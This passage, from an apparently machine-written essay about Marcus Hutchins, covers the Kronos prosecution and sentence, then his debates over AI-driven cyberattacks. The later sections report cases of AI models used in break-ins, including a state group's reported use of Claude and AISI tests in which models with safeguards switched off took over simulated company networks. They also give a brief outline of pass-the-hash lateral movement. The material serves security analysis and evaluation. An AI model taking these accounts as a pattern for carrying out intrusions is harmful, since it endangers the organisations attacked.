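Joseph wrote in her recommendation that there was "simply no authority" for the argument that software cannot be a device, as quoted in emptywheel's *When Insisting on the Letter of the Law Counts Amounts to Being "Hyper-Technical"* (2018). Her statement is hard to reconcile with the Ohio case, although the court there had already rejected the claim on another ground. Stadtmueller agreed with the majority of courts that had considered the question. He added that a "mechanism" can be a process or technique, and so seems to include software. The Ohio court had used the same word, from a dictionary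 definition of "device", to reach the opposite conclusion.

The defence had a decent argument from the law's wording. If the court had accepted it, though, the law would have covered a hidden microphone but not a program sold for the same purpose, and it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that.

### Selling malware that others use

The conspiracy count raised the question of whether it is a crime to write and sell malware that other people use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law, punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program and intentionally damages a computer by doing so. Kerr saw two difficulties for prosecutors. They had to show that Hutchins and Vinny wanted computers to be damaged, but the two might not have cared what buyers did after paying. They also had to connect the sale to damage that would happen only if a buyer chose to use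 the malware. The defence added that malware is not contraband. The CFAA does not mention malware, and covers what people do with a program, whatever it is called.

The U.S. Attorney's Office replied in *United States' Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Indictment* (2018) that a conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so no one has to complete the crime. An attempt requires only a substantial step towards it, and prosecutors argued that the sale in Wisconsin was one.

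Prosecutors also changed their definition of malware. The first indictment defined it as code that allows unauthorised access to a computer, and the defence pointed out that access is not damage. The second defined it as code "intended to damage a computer", and Joseph relied on this definition when she found that the indictment alleged an intent to cause damage. At that stage a court asks only whether the indictment alleges every part of the offence, so whether the definition was true of Kronos was a matter for the trial. Stadtmueller left Hutchins's intent to the trial as well.

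Prosecutors would probably have had a better case at trial than Kerr could have known in 2017. In February 2015 Hutchins had personally sent Kronos to the acquaintance in California and helped him get it working. He admitted knowing that this man was involved in breaking into payment terminals and cash machines, which is much stronger evidence of intent than a sale to a stranger. Hutchins also admitted that installing either program changed data on the victim's computer, which would fit the CFAA's broad definition of damage as any impairment to the integrity of data or a system.

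### Why an American court

Hutchins had lived in Britain throughout. Hofmann, Klein and Stiller (2018), in *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Indictment*, conceded that there was evidence Congress meant the CFAA to reach hackers abroad, but argued that there was none for the Wiretap Act. They also argued that the prosecution as a whole was unfair, because Hutchins had not targeted the United States. If Kronos's potential to cause harm anywhere were enough, they wrote, any court in the world could try him.

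Prosecutors answered that his argument would make him immune everywhere. They pointed to the sale in Wisconsin, the copy he had sent to California, and a YouTube video promoting Kronos, to which Vinny had directed an informant in Wisconsin. Stadtmueller agreed that the indictment alleged conduct inside the United States, so he did not have to decide whether the Wiretap Act applies abroad. But he rejected the prosecutors' view that the usual presumption against applying American law abroad is weaker in criminal cases.

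The government's position is weakest on the two Wisconsin purchases, because the FBI arranged both. Wheeler objected that the buyer committed no crimes with the malware. But Vinny was willing to sell to a customer in Wisconsin, and the delivery to California did not depend on those purchases.

### What the plea left open

Stadtmueller's ruling settled jurisdiction for this case. The courts never fully answered the other two questions, because Hutchins gave up every claim in his pretrial motions as part of the plea agreement, along with the right to argue on appeal that the laws in question did not cover his conduct. No jury decided what he had intended, and no appeal court reviewed the reading of "device". Other judges are free to disagree with Stadtmueller.

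This worried Tor Ekeland, a lawyer who defends people in hacking cases. He said in *Marcus Hutchins' plea leaves unsettled whether writing certain types of code is illegal* (Dissent, 2019) that many companies legally use software with functions similar to those of Kronos, such as keystroke loggers, and that the outcome would encourage more prosecutions of programmers. The concern is reasonable for people who write tools with both legal and criminal uses, but Kronos is a poor example of such a tool because Vinny advertised it as a banking trojan on criminal forums. A company that sells testing tools openly to known customers would be much harder to convict on the same theory.

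### The sentence

Each count carried up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, so news reports said that Hutchins faced ten years. The realistic range was far lower. Federal guidelines convert the details of an offence into a score, and the score into a recommended range that judges can depart from. The adjustments both sides had accepted came to 13 points, or 11 after the deduction for accepting responsibility. For a first offender, 11 points means 8 to 14 months. Wheeler's *After Two Years, MalwareTech Is a Free Man* (emptywheel, 2019) also gives a maximum of 14 months.

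The main dispute was over financial loss, for which prosecutors had reserved the right to seek up to eight more points. They estimated the loss at $47,000 to $60,000, using data from a dark web site that had sold malware based on Hutchins's code. Prosecutor Benjamin Proctor told the court that the loss existed but was "very difficult to pin down". Marcia Hofmann, for the defence, said the estimate was too speculative. Stadtmueller agreed and added no points, which made Hutchins eligible for probation.

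He then compared Kronos with WannaCry, citing figures of over 8 billion worldwide and more than 120 million in the UK. He was almost certainly talking about money, although Courthouse News reported that the registration had prevented billions of infections. Even Kryptos Logic's highest estimate was 16 million infections, including repeats.

On 26 July 2019 Stadtmueller sentenced Hutchins to time served, meaning the few days he had already spent in jail, and one year of supervised release. The judge waived all fines because Hutchins could not afford them. WannaCry was a large part of the judge's reasoning, and he said that Hutchins would have received credit for it as cooperation if the case had come to court sooner. He also took into account that Hutchins had "turned the corner" before he was charged and had spent two years away from home. The judge thought the country needed people with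 such skills to fix its "woefully inadequate" security.

Stadtmueller said that Hutchins could serve his supervised release in Britain and that he wanted to keep him out of immigration custody. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the conviction barred Hutchins from staying in or visiting the United States. The judge suggested a pardon, which would let Hutchins return to work there, but noted that only the executive could grant one. Lawyers in the courtroom told Wheeler that the judge's suggestion was unprecedented, and Hofmann said afterwards that Hutchins would apply for a pardon.

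### Whether it was fair

MIT Technology Review's *A light sentence for a famous hacker has actually made the world safer* presents the outcome as good for security because it left a skilled defender free to work. Wheeler argued that the government should never have brought the case. She thought Britain had a better claim to prosecute, since virtually all the identified victims were overseas.

Prosecutors made no recommendation on the sentence, but they did not want the court to treat the offence as minor. They compared Hutchins to a man who robs banks for years, realises this is wrong and then designs better security systems. They wrote that he deserves credit for the change, but "he still bears responsibility for what he did". Their memorandum lists Kronos attacks on banks in several countries, and Polish authorities ranked Kronos among the four main banking trojans on Polish systems in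 2014. One security company had detected it more than 600 times by 2019, including over 100 times in the United States, so "virtually all" is an overstatement. Some detections may be false alarms, and the memorandum does not name anyone who lost money.

The lack of identified victims is weaker evidence in his favour than it seems. Hutchins and Vinny had designed the malware to go unnoticed and sold it over encrypted channels, and buyers often resold what they stole, so a victim might never learn where a thief had got the password. The court was right not to base a longer sentence on a guess. But the lack of proven losses doesn't mean there were none, and stopping WannaCry did not help the people whose bank details Kronos had stolen.

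His reform is a better argument for leniency than the comparison with WannaCry, which he stopped partly by luck. He told the court that he had made bad decisions as a teenager. This is true of UPAS Kit, but he was about 21 when Vinny sold Kronos to the informant in June 2015. Still, he left the business almost two years before his arrest, and within months of leaving he was publishing research on botnets, including Kelihos. Kelihos was spreading Kronos in late 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Charged for His Role in Creating the Kronos Banking Trojan*.

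## Teaching, streaming and the argument over AI-driven attacks

Hutchins stayed in the United States after his sentence, although KrebsOnSecurity had reported that the conviction barred him from staying. By spring 2024 he was living in Los Angeles, working as a software engineer on a security product and tracking criminals on the side, according to SC Magazine UK's *In Conversation with Marcus Hutchins*. He also said there that he had turned down a deal to "hand in all of my friends". This supports the theory that the government had wanted an informant, but it rests only on his word.

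Hutchins says he took part in several major botnet takedowns after WannaCry, but does not name them. The technical posts he features on his blog include one on attacking the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, over a network (August 2024). Others cover delivering malware through cached images (October 2025) and a flaw in Comodo Internet Security (June 2026).

In 2025 a contact offered him work at Expel, which announced the partnership that October. His Expel staff profile lists him as Principal Threat Researcher. His recent articles there examine SynkLoader, a new malware family, and a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw with no patch yet) used by the ransomware group The Gentlemen.

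He also teaches, and his site now has a section of labs and a Discord server. Three weeks before his sentencing he published a post objecting to YouTube's policy on hacking tutorials. In mid-2024 he wrote a weekly summary of security news. He left Twitter in about 2021, which he says improved his mental health, but still posts videos on YouTube and TikTok. He has joined a group that tries to steer young people out of cybercrime and into legitimate careers. In 2026 he gave a keynote on defending against faster attacks at Zero Trust World, a security conference in Orlando. While there, he recorded *Marcus Hutchins Hot Takes and AI*, an episode of the Down the Security Rabbithole Podcast.

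### Doubts about AI in general

Hutchins has questioned claims about AI and hacking since at least February 2023, when he published a post on MalwareTech about what ChatGPT would mean for cybercrime. He doubts claims about AI attacks partly because he has a low opinion of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In June 2025 he debated AI for two hours with Daniel Miessler, who hosts a podcast on security and AI. The show notes to Unsupervised Learning's *An AI Debate with Marcus Hutchins* (2025) summarize his view as "basically autocomplete", while Miessler considers AI the most important technology humans have built.

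Hutchins's own summary is milder than Miessler's. In *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, published in August 2025, he says LLMs are neither useless nor revolutionary. He thinks the big technology companies are spending rationally, because any of them could survive wasting $100 billion but might not survive a rival building an AI that learns and reasons better than people. He thinks the hype keeps investors patient in the meantime.

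He did not expect LLMs to become that AI. He argued that they reproduce patterns from their training data, citing a puzzle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Early models solved the standard version but failed when a lion replaced the wolf. Later models solved that version too, but he suspected that developers had corrected the answers to individual puzzles. He also asked why models trained on so much text had made no major discoveries, and he thought LLMs would soon stop improving or already had.

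The forecast was wrong. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models substantially beat that trend. His question about discoveries is also dated, even in his own field, because AI now helps find many previously unknown software flaws. Hutchins has since replied that these flaws are variations on insecure code that researchers have documented for decades, but so are most flaws that people find.

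Hutchins does use AI tools. In one experiment, he gave an LLM several thousand dollars and a brokerage account, and it traded on share prices that were more than a year old.

### AI-written malware

In April 2026 Hutchins discussed AI malware with his Expel colleague Aaron Walton in a video, *AI malware* (Finch, 2026). He was most annoyed by the claim that AI would produce unstoppable polymorphic malware, which rewrites its own code so that each copy looks different. Older antivirus programs searched for known sequences of bytes, so changing a few bytes could defeat them. Malware authors were doing this long before AI, and criminals already sell tools for it. Defenders responded by watching what a program does, such as which files it opens and which other programs it interferes with, because rewriting the code does not hide that behaviour.

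Hutchins also argues that writing malware faster with AI makes little difference to the victim, because attackers write it before they break in. The target faces the same program whether it took three months or three hours to write.

Hutchins had also tested AI himself, as an experienced malware author and while pretending to be a beginner. When he posed as a beginner, he got malware that did not work. Someone with moderate skills would get code that relied on common techniques, which antivirus programs detect most easily. As an expert, he could hand over some of the dull work and finish a little sooner. He rated the threat from AI malware at three out of ten, perhaps rising to five within two years, while Walton gave it six.

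But an intruder may not need clever malware. In flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer describes an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to break into at least 14 companies, with prompts as crude as "recon this". Walton mentioned a similar case in the video, in which one person used Anthropic's Claude to attack several Mexican government bodies. That attacker mainly exploited known flaws that the victims could have patched, and did work that would otherwise have taken a team. Hutchins's tests of malware writing have little bearing on either case, because the AI mainly helped carry out the break-ins.

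### The 80 per cent paper

Hutchins had a stronger case against a working paper from MIT's Sloan business school, which claimed that AI now powered 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. MIT apparently took the paper down after his friend Kevin Beaumont ridiculed it. Hutchins wrote that the paper counted an attack as AI-powered if the group behind it was known to use AI for anything, and never explained how this was known. The paper's stated sample was attacks from 2023 and 2024, but some of the groups it named had disappeared before 2023, and one before the first GPT model came out.

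He also said that he had tracked many of the groups at work and knew they did not use AI. Outsiders can check the dates but not this claim. In the Expel video he called the paper fraudulent and pointed out that it described WannaCry as AI-powered. These mistakes discredit the 80 per cent figure, but they suggest carelessness more than an intent to deceive. Hutchins made a smaller mistake himself when he dated the first generative AI model to November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, because earlier models already existed.

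### "Machine speed" and the 29 minutes

In the MalwareTech post *Machine Speed is a lie*, published on 3 September 2026, Hutchins made his fullest case against security vendors' claims that AI lets attackers move at "machine speed" and that only AI can stop them. He starts by arguing that LLMs are slow compared with earlier worms. The Morris worm infected about a tenth of the internet in under a day in 1988, and the number of computers infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003.

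This is true, but he goes on to acknowledge that vendors mostly mean something else. In a ransomware attack on a company, automated hacking often compromises the first computer, and then a person does most of the rest by hand. When support staff log in to a Windows computer remotely, it may keep a scrambled form of their password, called a hash, in memory. An intruder who copies the hash can often use it to log in elsewhere without learning the password. By repeating this, they may reach an administrator's account and encrypt the whole network.

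Hutchins thinks that a simple script could automate these steps on most networks, and that ransomware gangs have not bothered because they already succeed often enough. If he is right, the effort of building the automation has held them back, and AI reduces that effort.

Hutchins mainly argues that most attackers have not adopted generative AI. He says they prefer to buy ready-made criminal services, which work better and cost less, and that publicity makes AI attacks seem more common than they are. His example is PromptLock, which people called the first AI-powered ransomware until it turned out to be a university research project. The rest of his evidence is what he has seen in over a decade of studying criminals' servers and source code.

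flyingpenguin objects that nobody else can inspect this evidence, which is what Hutchins complains about in vendors. Ottenheimer also lists cases that Hutchins left out, including the Addis Ababa amateur. Another is Anthropic's report of November 2025 that a Chinese state group had used Claude against about thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although Ottenheimer distrusts the report because nobody outside Anthropic has corroborated it. A few cases cannot show what most attackers do. Still, Hutchins called AI-automated attacks "extremely rare", and he should have dealt with an amateur who broke into 14 companies.

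The dispute over speed is about breakout time, how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised computer to another or to gain higher privileges. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. Hutchins notes that the average was already falling before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. CrowdStrike also reported an 89 per cent rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI, but Hutchins found little evidence in its report that AI was making breakouts faster.

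Ottenheimer accuses him of accepting the breakout figures and rejecting the 89 per cent, though both come from the same company's data. This is only partly fair, because CrowdStrike can time an intruder's movements on its customers' computers but has much less direct evidence of whether the intruder uses AI. Ottenheimer is right that ChatGPT is a late starting point, since the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot was available in preview from June 2021, although Copilot probably did little for intruders that year. The bigger problem is that CrowdStrike's graph starts in 2021, so it shows less than two years of Hutchins's trend before ChatGPT.

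His argument about defence does not depend on why attackers are getting faster. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's security alerts and investigates them. When it confirms an intrusion, other departments often have to agree on a response before anyone disconnects computers or locks accounts. The whole process has to fit into those 29 minutes. If it takes 30, the average attacker will break out first, even if an AI assesses the alert instantly.

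The arithmetic is right, but an intruder who has broken out to a second computer may still need time to take over the network, so a response after 40 minutes could prevent most of the damage. Hutchins also accepts that a faster SOC would stop more attacks, as long as it stayed accurate.

He would rather defenders not depend on winning this race. Most security software can isolate a computer automatically when someone tries to copy passwords from its memory. Windows has Credential Guard, which keeps password hashes where an intruder cannot reach them, and LAPS, which gives each computer a different local administrator password. Firewalls can stop office computers from connecting directly to one another. None of this requires AI, and Ottenheimer agrees with the advice.

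Hutchins has a commercial interest in this argument. Expel describes itself in *Expel accelerates threat intelligence program to turn signal into shield* (McClary, 2025) as a provider of managed detection and response, a service in which outside analysts watch a customer's systems and respond to intrusions. Vendors that replace analysts with AI compete with it. But he also says that companies rely too heavily on SOCs, including ones they hire, a view that does not help sell Expel's service.

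### What an AI break-in costs

Hutchins argued that AI was poor value for criminals, citing AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The target was The Last Ones, a simulated company network with no active defenders. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

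Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Hutchins put the cost of an attempt at $2,500 to $12,500, depending on how many were output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Three of the ten attempts succeeded, so each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. He concluded that a criminal could easily hire several people for that money. Over AISI's 20 hours, his figure comes to about $400 to $2,100 an hour, so the comparison was reasonable for the model in that test.

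It was already out of date when he published it. AISI had reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which halves the cost per success. That version also took over Cooling Tower, a second test network that the earlier version had failed to take over. In June, Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better on hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

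Results AISI published on 1 December 2026 changed the comparison much more. Its new test network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Hutchins had said in April that LLMs would always need a human operator.

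| AISI's test | Successful runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | $8,000 to $42,000 per success |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | $4,000 to $21,000 per success, by the same method |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December | 12 of 12 | About $50 for the fastest run |

The $50 estimate comes from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which says the run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Slower runs may have cost more. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so a real company would be harder to break into. But Hutchins based his estimate of what criminals would pay on The Last Ones, which had no defenders either, and by that standard AI is now much cheaper than hiring people.

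Ottenheimer instead objected that Hutchins had priced a model criminals could not buy, since only about forty approved organisations had access to Mythos Preview. He pointed to the security company AISLE, which had reproduced one of Mythos's best-known finds with eight openly available models, one of which cost 11 cents per million tokens. He had matched two other finds himself for 75 cents. These prices are not comparable with Hutchins's, because finding a flaw in software is a smaller job than taking over a network. But criminals were always more likely to use cheap open models than Mythos.

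### The attacks of autumn 2026

When Hutchins published his post, officials were not seeing a wave of AI attacks either. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that there had been no comparable rise in cyberattacks. He quoted Dave Chismon, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warning that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders. Hutchins had similarly argued that an attacker's AI only has to get through, while a defender's has to avoid false alarms, keep services running and obey the law.

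More reports followed in October. Microsoft said a China-aligned group had automated attacks with an AI framework called Artex (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains*, 2026). A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 company websites (IBTimes UK's *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff*, 2026). In November the security expert David Kennedy described an AI-driven attack that stole a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes, but the incident remains unverified (IBTimes UK's *Living on Borrowed Time*, 2026).

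On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, the month of Hutchins's post. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had been attacked with AI frameworks originally designed for security testing, and that Artex was attracting the most attention. The NCSC largely blamed the availability of these frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In April Hutchins had argued that criminals lacked the money and researchers to build something like Mythos, but the attacks the NCSC described did not require them to.

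The NCSC did agree with Hutchins that AI was not creating new kinds of attack. It said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new, and that the tools gave them no new capabilities. AI was making attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left organisations that neglected basic security less room for error. Hutchins's advice to companies to expect "just faster versions of what already exists" and get the basics right still holds.

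His claim that attackers were not adopting AI at scale was defensible in early September but looked out of date by late November. The NCSC gave no figure for the share of attacks that use AI, so most attackers may still not use it. But a rise across several sectors is more than the occasional "half-hearted attempt" he had described.

Hutchins had promised to be "the first to raise the alarm" if major AI attacks came. In October he was showing TikTok viewers a bot that uses an LLM to keep online trolls arguing (Tech Times UK, *WannaCry Hero Builds AI Bot to Trap Internet Trolls in Endless Arguments*, 2026). As of 1 December, his MalwareTech blog listed no post about AI since the one in September, although he may have commented elsewhere.
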